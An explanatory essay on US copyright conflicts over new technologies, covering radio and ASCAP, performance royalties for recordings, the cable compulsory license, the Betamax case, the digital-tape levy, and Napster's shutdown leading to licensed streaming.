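### The broadcasters fight back

Payment didn't end the dispute. Having lost on copyright, the broadcasters tried nearly every other part of government, as Wu describes.

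| When | What the broadcasters tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Asking the Justice Department to act against ASCAP as a monopoly | It investigated and found no reason to sue |
| 1933–34 | Their own antitrust suit, followed by one from the Justice Department | The government asked to adjourn its case after two weeks of trial |
| Mid-1930s | The Duffy Bill, which would have abolished minimum damages for infringement | It died in Congress |
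| 1930s | State laws against owners who combine to set license fees | Introduced in 35 states and passed in ten, but courts soon blocked them |
| 1941 | A boycott of ASCAP's songs, with a new Justice Department suit | ASCAP agreed to a settlement |

The Duffy Bill would have left the composers' right in place but made it nearly worthless by removing minimum damages. One unlicensed broadcast of one song causes a small loss that's hard to prove, so a station could have ignored ASCAP and expected to pay very little if it lost in court.

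The boycott worked because ASCAP didn't control all music. A songwriter needed five hits to join, which kept out lesser-known writers and most of what people now call country and rhythm and blues. In 1939 the broadcasters set up their own collecting society, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI). For about a year their stations played only BMI's songs and songs out of copyright. An ASCAP lawyer later said that radio sets had been worth much less to lovers of good popular music during the boycott, but some stations reported that listeners praised the new selection.

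*Remick* had given ASCAP the power to refuse a station its catalog. That threat was serious only while stations needed the catalog to fill their schedules, and the boycott showed that they could manage without it, at least for a while.

ASCAP settled the Justice Department's case in 1941 by accepting a consent decree, a court-enforceable agreement. The two sides renegotiated it in 1950, after the movie industry had won its own antitrust case. The 1950 version required ASCAP to license anyone who asked and had a court set the fee if talks failed for 60 days. According to a 1976 article that Wu cites, every request for a court-set fee up to then had ended in a deal before the judge decided. Both sides presumably bargained based on the fee they expected the judge to set.

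### Why losing and winning led to similar results

Music publishers lost in court over piano rolls but won over radio. After both disputes, they had to license their music at prices they didn't control.

Fear of monopoly probably explains much of the similarity. Aeolian had exclusive contracts for the catalogs of many major publishers, and ASCAP represented most of the successful songwriters. Either could have used a veto to decide which companies got to use popular music. In each case the government let owners keep their right to be paid but took away their power to refuse a license. If so, a court victory gives owners less than it appears to, because the more music they control together, the more likely antitrust law is to limit what they can do with it. Two cases are only weak evidence for a general rule, though.

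ASCAP still benefited from winning in court. It had a real veto for about 16 years, and afterward its fees could rise with radio's income, while the fee for recordings stayed at two cents.

The prediction that deals come soon after the law becomes clear fits piano rolls well but radio poorly. The compulsory license for piano rolls came a year after the Supreme Court's ruling. For radio, *Remick* settled the copyright question in 1925, but most stations took about six years to start paying, and the fight went on for another decade after that. Someone defending Wu's theory could reply that the government's final position wasn't yet clear, because the broadcasters could still turn to Congress, the states and the Justice Department. That's a reasonable reading, but it weakens the prediction, because there's nearly always another part of government to turn to.

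Ginsburg suggests that judges favored ASCAP partly because they didn't think it wanted to destroy radio. But most music publishers also wanted money from piano roll makers, and they lost in court. That loss fits her explanation only if judges saw Aeolian's hopes of excluding its competitors as a threat to piano rolls, and Day's opinion doesn't discuss those hopes.

Both disputes count as payment under the test set out earlier, but neither is a good example of owners first trying to stop a technology. The publishers were taking one roll maker's money before they sued its competitor. In radio, most of the resistance came from stations opposing the license.

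### Why record labels and performers get nothing from AM and FM

When an FM station plays "The Ferry Home", Dora earns money as the songwriter, but her label and the singer don't. In 1940 a federal appeals court ruled that a station that bought a record could play it on the air as often as it liked without permission to use the recording. Like music publishers after 1908, labels had clearly lost in court and could next turn to Congress. Publishers had a fee within a year, but labels still don't get one when FM stations play their records.

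Timing is part of the reason. Composers already had a performance right when radio appeared, so they needed only a favorable court ruling. Recordings had no federal copyright until 1972, so labels and performers needed a new law, and by then broadcasters were well organized to oppose it.

Their own side was also divided. Rosenblatt and Singer describe decades of failed bills, during which labels and performers disagreed over who should own the right, and songwriters and publishers didn't want to share royalties with either. Even the musicians' union, which used a recording ban to fight records, objected to a copyright in recordings, partly because it worried that a royalty fixed by law would weaken its members' bargaining position with the labels.

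By the late 1960s the record labels were more concerned about bootleg albums than about radio, which made a deal possible. The Sound Recording Act of 1971 gave them rights over copying and distribution but not over performances. Broadcasters softened their opposition because the law cost radio stations nothing.

Labels had less reason to seek payment from radio stations because they had long regarded airplay as advertising. As early as 1923, the president of the company behind Okeh Records said there was "no doubt about it at all" that radio helped sell records. Digital radio changed their view because listeners could make perfect copies of what they heard and might stop buying records.

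Congress responded in 1995 with the Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings Act, which requires payment for recordings only when they are transmitted digitally. It exempted AM and FM broadcasts. The compulsory license for internet radio described earlier comes from this law and also covers satellite radio, while on-demand services have to negotiate with labels. This gave labels a veto over the services most likely to replace record sales and a regulated payment from those that work more like radio. A 2018 law extended the digital right to recordings from before 1972.

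A station can therefore owe different amounts for broadcasting and streaming the same program. If it plays "The Ferry Home" on the air and also streams it online, Dora is owed money for both, but the label and singer are owed money only for the stream. The share of listening to AM and FM stations that happens by stream is uncertain. Rosenblatt and Singer cite one survey that found 39 percent and another that found 13 percent. Stations distributed the survey with the higher figure, so it may have reached unusually devoted listeners.

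Rosenblatt and Singer attribute the lack of an AM and FM right mainly to geography. The four largest radio chains own less than a fifth of the country's roughly 15,000 stations, and most of the rest belong to small and medium-sized businesses in every part of the country. The recording industry is concentrated in New York, Tennessee, California and Florida. Most members of Congress therefore hear from local broadcasters about these bills, but far fewer hear from a local record business. In 1909 the industry that would have to pay was much weaker because its biggest company had sided with the copyright owners.

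The latest attempt is the *American Music Fairness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which senators from both parties introduced in January 2025. It would require AM and FM stations to pay for recordings at rates set by the Copyright Royalty Board, on top of what they already pay composers (Oxenford, *Congressional Hearing on American Music Fairness Act Proposing New Music Royalty*, 2025). The proposal got a Senate hearing in December 2025, the first on the issue in 16 years according to *Senate challenges radio industry in hearing over performance rights* (Robertson, 2025). Broadcasters warned that the royalty could endanger local stations financially. Huppe (2025) reminded the senators that a similar bill got out of committee after the 2009 hearing, but it never reached the Senate floor.

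The new bill had made little progress by July 2026, when ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026) reported about a dozen cosponsors, compared with 370 for a bill to require AM radios in new cars. "There has been no movement," the head of the National Association of Broadcasters said of the royalty talks, and blamed the recording industry for offering only its own bill.

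Europe has since added some pressure. The European Commission is moving to let European stations stop paying American performers, who could lose nearly $300 million a year, unless American stations pay European ones (Houghton, 2026, *58 Music Icons Demand Action As $300M US Royalty Cut Looms*). But those performers already support the bill. American broadcasters would lose nothing, so the move gives them no direct reason to compromise.

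*The American Music Fairness Act* (2026), a September post on The Trichordist, a blog that supports the bill, suggested that Congress might attach the bill to a larger package after the November elections. News coverage through mid-November did not report that the bill had passed.

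## What happened when owners tried to stop cable television and home recording?

Television broadcasters are a better example of resistance followed by payment than the music publishers are. They held cable television back for most of the 1960s, and the owners of broadcast programs later accepted a compulsory license. Film studios also tried to stop the video recorder but never got a fee for home recording.

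### From helpful antenna to rival

Cable television began in the late 1940s in places with poor broadcast reception. In Astoria, Oregon, and other small towns, operators put up tall antennas and ran wires from them to people's homes. Wu explains that these systems complemented broadcasting because they gave stations extra viewers.

Operators then began using microwave relays to bring in stations from other cities. A Philadelphia system could offer independent stations from New York to people who already had local television. By the late 1950s, broadcasters saw cable as a competitor and were accusing operators of "signal piracy" because the operators paid nothing for the programs they carried.

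The broadcasters' main economic argument was that cable reduced stations' advertising revenue even when people watched as much television as before. If a household in St. Louis used cable to watch a Memphis station, advertisers in St. Louis lost a viewer, but advertisers in Memphis wouldn't pay to reach someone who lived too far away to visit their shops.

### One consent in four years

The broadcasters and their allies tried to control cable through the common law, copyright suits and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

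The common-law claim relied on a 1918 Supreme Court decision that had stopped one news agency from taking another's fresh reports. Broadcasters argued that cable operators were taking their signals in much the same way. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1964 because it thought the broadcasters were really asking for copyright protection and would have to seek it under copyright law.

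The FCC was more helpful to the broadcasters. It had declined to regulate cable in the late 1950s, but by 1966 it had accepted most of their case. It required cable systems to carry local stations and limited their duplication of those stations' programs. It also barred them from bringing distant stations into the 100 largest markets without a waiver, which required local broadcasters' consent.

That gave broadcasters a veto. Wu cites a 1976 article in which Michael Botein found that broadcasters consented to imported signals only once between 1968 and 1972. Wu concedes that the system may not have had enough time to work, but thinks broadcasters were probably withholding consent to weaken a competitor.

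The joint-profit condition from earlier also predicts refusal here. A distant station would take many of its viewers from the local stations whose consent the operator needed, so a deal would have had to cover those stations' losses. Cable operators may have offered too little, but we'd expect more than one deal in four years if there had been many prices that both sides could accept.

### Two losses in the Supreme Court

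The first major copyright suit was about cable systems in two hilly West Virginia towns, Clarksburg and Fairmont. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), about 7,900 of the 11,442 households in the Clarksburg area subscribed in 1960. Customers paid $3.75 to $5 a month for five stations from cities 52 to 82 miles away. United Artists owned films that those stations broadcast, and its contracts with the stations didn't permit cable systems to carry the films. Some of the contracts expressly prohibited it.

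The case depended on whether the cable company had "performed" the films under a 1909 statute. The appeals court considered how much the company had done to bring about the viewing, and ruled against the company. Justice Potter Stewart thought that test would also make infringers of landlords who put up shared antennas, and even of television manufacturers. He looked instead at the function cable served. Broadcasters perform because they choose programs and send them out, while viewers don't perform because they only receive them. Stewart concluded that a cable system was more like a viewer with a very good antenna, since it carried whatever the stations sent without editing it.

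Justice Abe Fortas, the only dissenter, thought this test was too vague. He pointed out that a television camera at a play does the same job as a spectator's eye, so by that logic it wouldn't be performing either. He preferred to follow a 1931 decision that a hotel performed music when it piped a radio broadcast into its rooms. But he wasn't happy with the legal tools available, and compared using them to "trying to repair a television set with a mallet".

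The government's lawyer had suggested a compromise in which cable systems would be liable in principle but would have an automatic license within the area a station normally reached. The Court left any compromise to Congress. The House had recently considered a bill with detailed rules for cable, but members removed them during a dispute over which committee should handle communications.

Program owners had another suit pending, against cable systems that imported much more distant signals. One system's signals came from more than 450 miles away, too far for any local antenna to receive. An appeals court ruled that importing such signals was a performance, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision in *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System* in 1974. Six justices thought distance did not change cable's function.

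The owners had also argued that imports would hurt the market for reruns. A producer often couldn't recover its costs from a program's first network broadcast and had to sell repeats to stations in other cities. Those repeats would be worth less if cable had already shown the program there. The majority replied that cable expanded the audience, and that owners could still earn money from advertisers based on everyone who watched. This assumed that advertisers would pay for distant viewers, which the broadcasters had denied.

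### Why cable agreed to pay

Cable companies had won both cases, but in 1970 cable still reached only about 6 percent of households, and FCC rules kept it out of most big cities. Broadcasters could therefore offer to support looser rules in return for copyright payments.

They also had reasons not to wait. New commissioners could repeal the restrictions, and cable's audience had tripled between 1966 and 1970. According to Wu, broadcasters had a stake in 30 percent of cable companies by 1966, so they would gain from letting cable grow and pay.

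In 1971 the main cable, broadcasting and programming interests agreed on a compromise along these lines, but not everyone stuck to it. Teleprompter, one of the largest cable companies, told Congress that the deal had been "pushed down the throat" of the industry. CBS continued its lawsuit, hoping to win full copyright control. Jack Valenti, the film studios' chief lobbyist, warned Congress in 1975 that an exemption for cable would create "a huge parasite in the marketplace".

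Congress enacted the compulsory license in 1976, two years after *Teleprompter*. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court described overturning *Fortnightly* as one of Congress's primary purposes. The timing fits the prediction that deals follow clear rulings, even when the owner loses. But the owners' bargaining power came largely from FCC restrictions on cable companies. Although these restrictions weren't copyright licenses and earned no one a fee, they gave the companies a reason to accept a license fee.

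The FCC repealed its main remaining limits on imported programs in 1980. Cable grew from nearly 10 million subscribers in 1975 to nearly 40 million in 1985. Wu attributes this growth to the end of the restrictions, although satellites also began delivering new channels such as HBO to cable systems during this period.

### How the cable fee works

To use the license, a cable system must pay a fee, carry the programs at the same time as the broadcast, and leave the programs and advertisements unchanged.

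A large cable system's fee depends on what subscribers pay for service that includes broadcast channels and on how many distant stations the system carries, but not on what anyone watches. A distant independent station counts as one "distant signal equivalent", while a distant network affiliate or public station counts as a quarter.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Royalty fee for compulsory license for secondary transmission by cable systems* gives the rates that applied from the second half of 2000. The first equivalent cost 0.956 percent of gross receipts, the next three cost 0.630 percent each, and any more cost 0.296 percent each. Suppose a system took in $1 million over six months and carried three distant independent stations and two distant network affiliates, for a total of 3.5 equivalents. It owed:

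- 0.956% × $1,000,000 = $9,560 for the first equivalent
- 2.5 × 0.630% × $1,000,000 = $15,750 for the rest

The total is $25,310, or about 2.5 percent of receipts. A large system with no distant stations still had to pay a minimum of 0.956 percent.

Smaller systems have simpler rates. Under the U.S. Code's *17 USC 111. Limitations on exclusive rights*, a system just below the $527,600 threshold pays 0.5 percent on its first $263,800 and 1 percent on the rest, no matter how many distant stations it carries.

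A high enough regulated price can work somewhat like a veto. After the FCC relaxed its rules on importing distant signals, the tribunal that set cable fees decided in 1982 to charge cable systems 3.75 percent of receipts for each additional signal that the old rules would have barred. Many systems dropped stations rather than pay.

Owners can also wait a long time for their money, because they must agree on how to divide it or ask the Copyright Royalty Board to decide. The Copyright Royalty Board (2025) began its proceeding on royalties for 2022 in August 2025. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Statement of Financing* (2025) lists $184 million in royalties received that fiscal year and about $1.76 billion available for distribution, more than nine years of receipts at that rate. These totals also include royalties from satellite television and digital audio recorders.

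In 1992 Congress gave broadcasters a new veto over cable's use of their signals, similar to a rule the FCC had proposed in 1968. This time most broadcasters made deals, usually in exchange for space for additional channels rather than cash. Using their veto in the 1960s had done them little harm, but they now depended on cable to reach much of their own audience, so refusing would have hurt them too.

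### Universal against the Betamax

Sony introduced its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and Universal and Disney sued the next year. They argued that taping films and programs off the air infringed copyright, and that Sony was responsible because it sold the recorder knowing people would use it this way. The studios wanted damages and an injunction against making and selling the recorder. Samuelson writes that they aimed to outlaw the technology and require a significant redesign to prevent infringement.

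Sony won at trial in 1979 but lost on appeal in 1981. The appeals court suggested that a continuing royalty might be a better remedy than an injunction, so the case could easily have ended in something like a compulsory license. The Supreme Court heard arguments twice before ruling for Sony, 5–4, in January 1984.

Justice John Paul Stevens borrowed a principle from patent law. Someone who sells an ordinary product isn't responsible for buyers' infringement merely because of the sale, as long as the product is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. Stevens found two such uses for the Betamax:

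- **Recording with permission.** Some copyright owners didn't mind home taping. Fred Rogers, the host of a popular children's program, testified that he was happy for families to record it.
- **Time-shifting.** This means recording a program to watch it once at a later time. Stevens considered it fair use even without permission, because it was private and noncommercial and the studios hadn't shown that it was likely to harm them.

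Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought that copying an entire program for ordinary entertainment was not the kind of productive use the doctrine was meant to protect. He also thought that owners should only have to show potential harm, since actual harm from a new technology is hard to prove early on. The majority didn't decide whether people could keep a permanent library of tapes.

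According to Samuelson, five million American households owned video recorders by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. Under Universal's theory, everyone who had taped a program without permission was an infringer. A ruling for the studios would therefore have been awkward to enforce, and an outright ban would have been unpopular.

While the case was pending, Congress had several bills before it, some to exempt home taping and others to create a compulsory license, but it waited for the Court. In 1982 Valenti told a House subcommittee that the video recorder was as dangerous to film producers as the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone. He was testifying in favor of a royalty on recorders and blank tapes, though people often quote the remark as proof that Hollywood wanted a ban.

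Record labels asked for something similar. Rosenblatt and Singer describe bills from the same year that would have legalized home audio taping in return for a levy of up to 25 percent of a tape recorder's wholesale price. The levy would also have raised the price of a high-quality 90-minute blank cassette by about 30 percent. The electronics industry strongly opposed the bills, and they failed.

Congress didn't put a levy on video recorders or ordinary cassette recorders after the 1984 ruling, even though music publishers had turned a court defeat into a compulsory license in 1909 and program owners had done the same with cable. Unlike Sony, the cable companies still needed relief from the FCC. Sony could already sell its recorders freely, so it had little reason to support a fee. A levy would also have raised prices for millions of people who were used to taping for free.

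### How the studios made money from video

Studios began selling films on cassette years before the Supreme Court decided the case. In 1977 Twentieth Century Fox licensed 50 films to a small company called Magnetic Video, which sold them to the public. By the early 1980s Universal and Disney, which were trying to stop the sale of home video recorders, were also selling cassettes to play on them.

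Universal's parent company, MCA, had spent years developing its own home video system, DiscoVision, which played films from discs but couldn't record. Universal therefore objected to home recording rather than home viewing.

Video stores soon began buying cassettes and renting them out. Studios disliked this at first because the law let a store rent out a cassette it had bought without paying the studio again. Studios often responded by charging stores much more for new releases than an ordinary customer would pay. Later, they sold popular films cheaply to the public or took a share of rental income.

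By the late 1980s, American studios were earning more from home video than from American theaters. The home video business grew further with the DVD. In 2004 Americans spent more than $20 billion buying and renting videos, compared with less than $10 billion on movie tickets. The studios received only part of these amounts, because retailers and theaters kept a share.

The studios lost the dispute over home taping and adapted to it without a license. Someone who taped a film from television owed them nothing. The studios were paid for prerecorded cassettes, but they sold or licensed those films voluntarily. Counting video as a case where "resistance ended in licensing" confuses these two uses.

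### The levy on digital recorders

Sony introduced digital audio tape, or DAT, in 1987. A copy of an ordinary cassette sounds slightly worse than the tape it was made from, but a digital copy can be as good as the original, and so can a copy of that copy. Record labels worried that people could make a long chain of perfect copies from a single disc.

The labels and manufacturers had already agreed on a technical limit when Sammy Cahn and the music publishers sued Sony in 1990. Samuelson says the suit aimed to outlaw DAT machines because people would mostly use them to make permanent copies of music. Peters's explanation, that the deal left songwriters unpaid, fits the settlement better. But the threat of a ban probably made the levy possible, because the Betamax ruling had protected time-shifting and nobody could be sure it would also protect permanent copies.

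Timing helped the owners too. Few Americans had bought a DAT recorder, so a levy wouldn't take away something millions of people already enjoyed. Manufacturers had also delayed selling the machines in the United States and wanted to end the legal uncertainty. Neither was true of ordinary cassette recorders in 1982.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 combined the levy with copy controls. Every digital audio recorder had to include a system that let people copy an original recording but not make digital copies of that copy. Someone could still make ten copies of a disc for friends, but the friends couldn't copy theirs digitally.

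The law divided the levy by formula. A manufacturer that sold a recorder for $300 owed $6. Of that, $4 went to a fund for recordings, mainly for labels and performers, and $2 went to a fund for compositions, which songwriters and publishers split equally. All songwriters therefore shared $1 from that sale. Dora's portion would depend on how much her music sold or was broadcast, not on whether the buyer copied "The Ferry Home."

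The computer industry had lobbied to keep hard drives out of the law, according to Samuelson. This mattered little in 1992, when few people stored music on computers. By 1998 people could copy a CD to a computer as compressed MP3 files and move them to a portable player such as Diamond Multimedia's Rio, which held only a few songs. The labels' trade association sued to stop the Rio, arguing that Diamond had neither paid the levy nor installed the required copy controls.

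A federal appeals court ruled for Diamond in 1999. The law covered devices that copied from digital music recordings, but the Rio copied files from a hard drive. The judges decided that a hard drive wasn't a music recording because it also held programs and other data. Computers weren't covered either, because recording music wasn't their primary purpose. The levy therefore didn't apply to any of the equipment people used to copy music from a CD to a computer and then to a player.

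Next TV's *Copyright Royalty Funds From Cable Diminish for Third Straight Year* reports that the levy brought in about $5.3 million in 2000, its best year, and $4,829.83 in 2017. Even the peak was tiny compared with the industry's billions of dollars in annual sales.

The ruling was only one reason. The owners had also negotiated a payment for a particular kind of machine, and consumers chose a different one. Rosenblatt and Singer note that DAT never became a consumer music format and that the recordable CDs covered by the law were never popular. Even if the Rio had been subject to the levy, the computer would still have been exempt.

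### Was Hollywood wrong to resist?

People often cite the studios' later profits as evidence that the studios misunderstood their own interests. The best support for this view is that recorders sold much better than machines that could only play films. RCA launched one such machine, a videodisc player, in 1981 and abandoned it in 1984 after losing more than $500 million. DiscoVision also struggled. The difference in sales suggests that many people bought recorders partly to tape television and then became customers for prerecorded films. If so, an injunction would have greatly delayed a business that later earned the studios more than theaters did.

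Record labels had a similar experience. They had worried about cassette recorders since the 1960s, but prerecorded cassettes overtook vinyl records in 1984 and remained the music industry's largest source of revenue until CDs passed them in 1990, according to Rosenblatt and Singer.

But income from sales and rentals doesn't measure losses from copying. Suppose the studios earned 100 from prerecorded video and lost 15 because some people taped films instead of buying them, or because reruns became less valuable. The recorder would still have left them 85 better off, so banning it would have been a mistake, but they could sensibly have asked for a levy to cover the 15 they lost.

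Sales figures don't show whether the true loss was 15, zero or 40. To estimate it, we'd need to know what people would have bought if they had owned the same machines but couldn't record. Surveys of how many people make copies don't measure this. Samuelson cites a survey by a congressional research office that found four in ten Americans had taped music at home, but many of those tapes may have been of records they already owned or would never have bought.

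The profits are therefore good evidence against the injunction that Universal and Disney asked for, but weak evidence about the royalty that Valenti wanted. It's also possible that the studios sued mainly to get a royalty and would never have insisted on a ban. In that case, their mistake was to overestimate their chances in court, though only slightly, since they lost 5–4.

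## Why was Napster shut down while streaming was licensed?

Record labels had a much stronger case against Napster than the film studios had against Sony, and they closed the service in 2001, two years after it opened. Napster's users moved to other free software, and sales of recorded music kept falling for more than a decade. The labels now get most of their income from services such as Spotify, which offer nearly any song on request, as Napster did, but pay for the music.

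### An index of other people's music

Shawn Fanning and Sean Parker launched Napster in June 1999. Someone who wanted "The Ferry Home" installed a free program and chose a folder of MP3 files to share. The program sent the names of those files to Napster's computers, which numbered about 150 according to the district court's *DMCA Ruling*. Napster combined the names into an index of everything its connected users were offering.

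The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) describes the next steps. The user typed a title or an artist, and Napster's server searched the index for file names containing those words. When the user picked a file, the server sent back the internet address of the computer that held it. The two computers then connected directly and copied the song, so the recording never passed through Napster's machines.

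Eighteen record companies sued Napster on December 6, 1999. Because Napster hadn't copied any songs itself, they relied on secondary liability, which makes one party responsible for another's infringement. Rosenblatt and Singer describe its two main forms as contributory infringement, which means knowing about the infringement and materially helping it, and vicarious infringement, which means being able to supervise the infringement and having a direct financial interest in it.

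The index exposed Napster to both claims. Sony had no further contact with a Betamax after selling it, but Napster helped with every search and could have removed a file name or blocked a user. According to the Internet Law Treatise's *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster Inc*, the appeals court held that an operator who learns of specific infringing files on its system and doesn't remove them can be liable. Napster charged nothing, but the free music attracted the users it hoped to make money from later.

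Napster argued that its users were sampling songs before buying them or accessing music they already owned on CD. The judges rejected this because users were also distributing whole songs to strangers. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, had found that as much as 87 percent of the available files might be copyrighted. She also found, and the Ninth Circuit agreed, that Napster reduced CD sales to college students and made it harder for the labels to start selling downloads.

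The ruling protected the labels' chance to enter the online music market, which at least one of them had been avoiding. In The Register's *How to fix the broken internet economy* (2012), Chris Castle, a lawyer who later worked for Napster, recalls asking a major label for a license on behalf of a startup in 1997. An executive replied, "We've decided we're going to be last to market."

### A billion-dollar offer

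One of the five major labels settled with Napster without the other four, before the appeals court ruled. BMG, which belonged to the German media company Bertelsmann, made the deal in October 2000 and invested a reported $50 million, according to IT World Canada.

On February 20, 2001, eight days after the appeals court ruling, Napster (2001) announced an offer to pay $1 billion over five years, which it had been presenting privately to the major labels for six months. The major labels would share $150 million a year, divided according to how often people transferred their files, and independent artists and labels would receive $50 million a year. CBS News' *Napster Settlement Offer Rejected* reported that Napster planned to charge between $2.95 and $9.95 a month. At $5 a month, it would have needed about 3.3 million subscribers, or 7 percent of its estimated 50 million users, to cover these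 payments alone.

The other four majors refused. Sony said the offer made no sense for an industry with $40 billion in annual revenue, and the labels also doubted that Napster could keep the files secure. IFPI, the international recording industry's trade body, told the legal news service Out-Law that there would be "the right environment" to discuss licenses only after Napster obeyed the court and removed infringing files.

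The proposed $200 million a year was half a percent of $40 billion. Under the joint-profit condition described earlier, the labels were right to refuse if a licensed Napster would have reduced sales by more than that compared with no file-sharing at all. But they couldn't choose to have no file-sharing, because other free programs, such as Gnutella, were already available when Napster made its offer. An injunction could stop Napster without getting its users to buy music again.

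Even so, the labels may have been right to reject the offer. Napster had no subscription income, so its guarantee depended entirely on its backers. Its users could also have switched to the free programs as soon as it began charging.

### The end of the company

In July 2000, Patel had first ordered Napster to stop helping users copy the plaintiffs' music, but the appeals court suspended that injunction while it considered the case. In 2001 the court upheld most of the order but required the labels to identify the infringing files. Napster then tried to block those files by name, but users had named them themselves, so a misspelled title could get through.

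Napster went offline in July 2001 to install a better filter. It told the court that the new system could block 99.4 percent of the infringing material the labels had identified, but Patel would not let the service reopen until the filter blocked all of that material. Some of the industry insiders whom the law professor Michael Carrier later interviewed agreed with the ruling but thought the court should have asked for Napster's best efforts instead, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work. The labels could reply that even a 0.6 percent failure rate would let through many files. CBS News quoted the appeals court as saying that up to 10,000 files were transferred a second, and 0.6 percent of that is 60 files a second.

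That September, Napster agreed to pay songwriters and music publishers $26 million for past use and a $10 million advance on future royalties. But it also needed the labels' permission to use the recordings, as Out-Law explained, and its talks with them never produced a deal. Napster filed for bankruptcy in June 2002. A judge blocked its sale to Bertelsmann, and the software company Roxio bought the name and other assets for about $5 million. Roxio put the name on a licensed service that used none of the original technology.

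Music publishers and rival labels sued Bertelsmann, arguing that its investment had kept Napster running, and Universal alone received $60 million in a settlement. The lawsuits gave other investors a strong reason not to finance a file-sharing company while it negotiated for licenses.

### Grokster and the suits against users

The next generation of programs had no central index. Kazaa, Grokster and Morpheus spread the index across users' computers, so that no single server listed who had which files. Searches were less efficient, but the companies could claim they didn't know what anyone was copying and couldn't stop it. Kazaa's owner was incorporated in Vanuatu, and Grokster was based on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

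The argument worked for a while. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that Grokster and StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus, weren't liable because their software had legitimate uses, as the Betamax did. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in June 2005. Justice David Souter wrote that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of encouraging infringement, whatever else the product can do. The companies had courted former Napster users, and their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more. Souter's rule made it much less useful to design a program that kept its maker ignorant, because a court could now consider the maker's intentions.

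Grokster closed that November. Kazaa's owner settled in 2006 for more than $100 million, and LimeWire, which a court shut down in 2010, paid the labels $105 million. iMesh tried to become legitimate by installing software to recognize copyrighted recordings, blocking free copies and offering the songs for 99 cents each. It never became popular, according to Rosenblatt and Singer.

While the Grokster case was in progress, the labels also sued ordinary users. Their trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), announced the first 261 suits in September 2003. By December 2008, when the RIAA said it would stop, the labels had taken action against about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars.

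Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman accused of sharing 24 songs, went to trial instead. The first jury awarded the labels $222,000, a second awarded $1.92 million and a third $1.5 million. In 2012 an appeals court restored the original $222,000, or $9,250 for each song, when Apple was selling songs for about a dollar. The suits may have frightened some people away from file-sharing, but they didn't reverse the fall in sales.

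### From the labels' own services to Spotify

The major labels opened two subscription services of their own in December 2001. Universal and Sony owned pressplay, while Warner, EMI and BMG were partners in MusicNet. Each offered music only from its participants' catalogs, so a listener who wanted songs from all five majors needed both. The early MusicNet plan cost $9.95 a month for 100 streams and 100 downloads that expired after 30 days. The Justice Department investigated the ventures for possible antitrust violations but closed the case without taking action. Neither service did well, and the labels had sold both by 2005.

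Rhapsody, run by an independent company, did better at getting licenses. In July 2002 it became the first on-demand streaming service with music from all the major labels, which had invested in its parent company. But people had to listen on a computer and weren't used to paying a monthly fee for music they would lose when they stopped paying.

Apple's iTunes Music Store opened in April 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents each, of which the labels received about 70 cents. The labels' risk was limited at first because the store worked only on Apple's computers, which few people owned. Six months later they let Apple open it to Windows users. The Jotwell review reports that labels had earlier wanted $3.25 a track. They had also preferred to sell whole albums, but Apple let customers buy single songs. In 2009 the labels won more flexible prices, up to $1.29, and Apple removed copy protection from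 the songs it sold.

Spotify launched in Europe in 2008 and the United States in 2011. It offered a free version with advertising and a paid version without it. By 2011 many people also had smartphones and mobile connections fast enough for streaming, which Rhapsody's customers had lacked in 2002.

The labels demanded a lot for their catalogs. The major labels and an agency for independents reportedly owned about 18 percent of Spotify after its European launch. In a 2011 contract that leaked in 2015, Spotify promised Sony advances of up to $42.5 million over three years. Sony's basic share was 60 percent of Spotify's revenue, multiplied by Sony's share of listening. If Spotify took in $10 million in a month and Sony's recordings accounted for a quarter of streams, Sony would earn $1.5 million, which would count against the advance. The contract also entitled Sony to any better terms that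 Spotify gave another label.

Songwriters have less control than labels over streaming, because Spotify can get the right to reproduce Dora's composition through a compulsory license. Until recently, Spotify needed a separate license, or at least a notice, for each song, while labels and artists were releasing tens of thousands of tracks a day. Many songwriters went unpaid, and some sued. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced the song-by-song system with a compulsory blanket license and a new collecting society, which the streaming services fund.

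The RIAA's figures for US sales, at the prices consumers paid, show how long the recovery took:

| Year | What happened | Revenue | In 2024 dollars, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Napster launched | $14.6 billion | $27 billion |
| 2003 | Apple opened its store | $11.9 billion | $20 billion |
| 2011 | Spotify reached the United States | About $7 billion | $10 billion |
| 2015 | Streaming narrowly passed downloads | About $7 billion | $9 billion |
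| 2024 | Streaming made up over four-fifths of revenue | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion |

File-sharing was one of several causes of the decline. Many people had finished replacing their old records with CDs, and selling single songs reduced income from albums. Neither closing Napster nor opening Apple's store restored the old business, although the store slowed the decline for a time. After adjusting for inflation, the industry was still about a third smaller in 2024 than in 1999.

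### Did the labels give in?

The record labels destroyed Napster, along with nearly every successor that built a large audience before asking permission, and licensed companies that asked first. They did not give in, in the sense of losing the power to refuse. They could also refuse Spotify their recordings, which helps explain why they received advances and shares in the company.

The labels did give way on what they sold and what it cost. In 1999, someone who wanted one song often had to buy a CD for about $15. By 2011, they could buy the song for about a dollar or listen to it on Spotify for free. The labels chose to license these services, but they were competing with free copies they had failed to eliminate. The price of a licensed service had to reflect both their power to refuse Apple and Spotify a license and their limited ability to stop listeners from copying music.

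Masnick's *When You Let Incumbents Veto Innovation, You Get Less Innovation* describes the lawsuits as the labels' opening move in a negotiation. The labels would sue for a huge sum, then demand a large advance, high royalties and part of the company. A startup that refused would probably fail. This suggests that some of the suits were about price from the beginning, as the suit over digital tape recorders had been. Price doesn't explain every case. One founder told Carrier that his company had offered the labels "a blank check" and that they "just wanted us dead."

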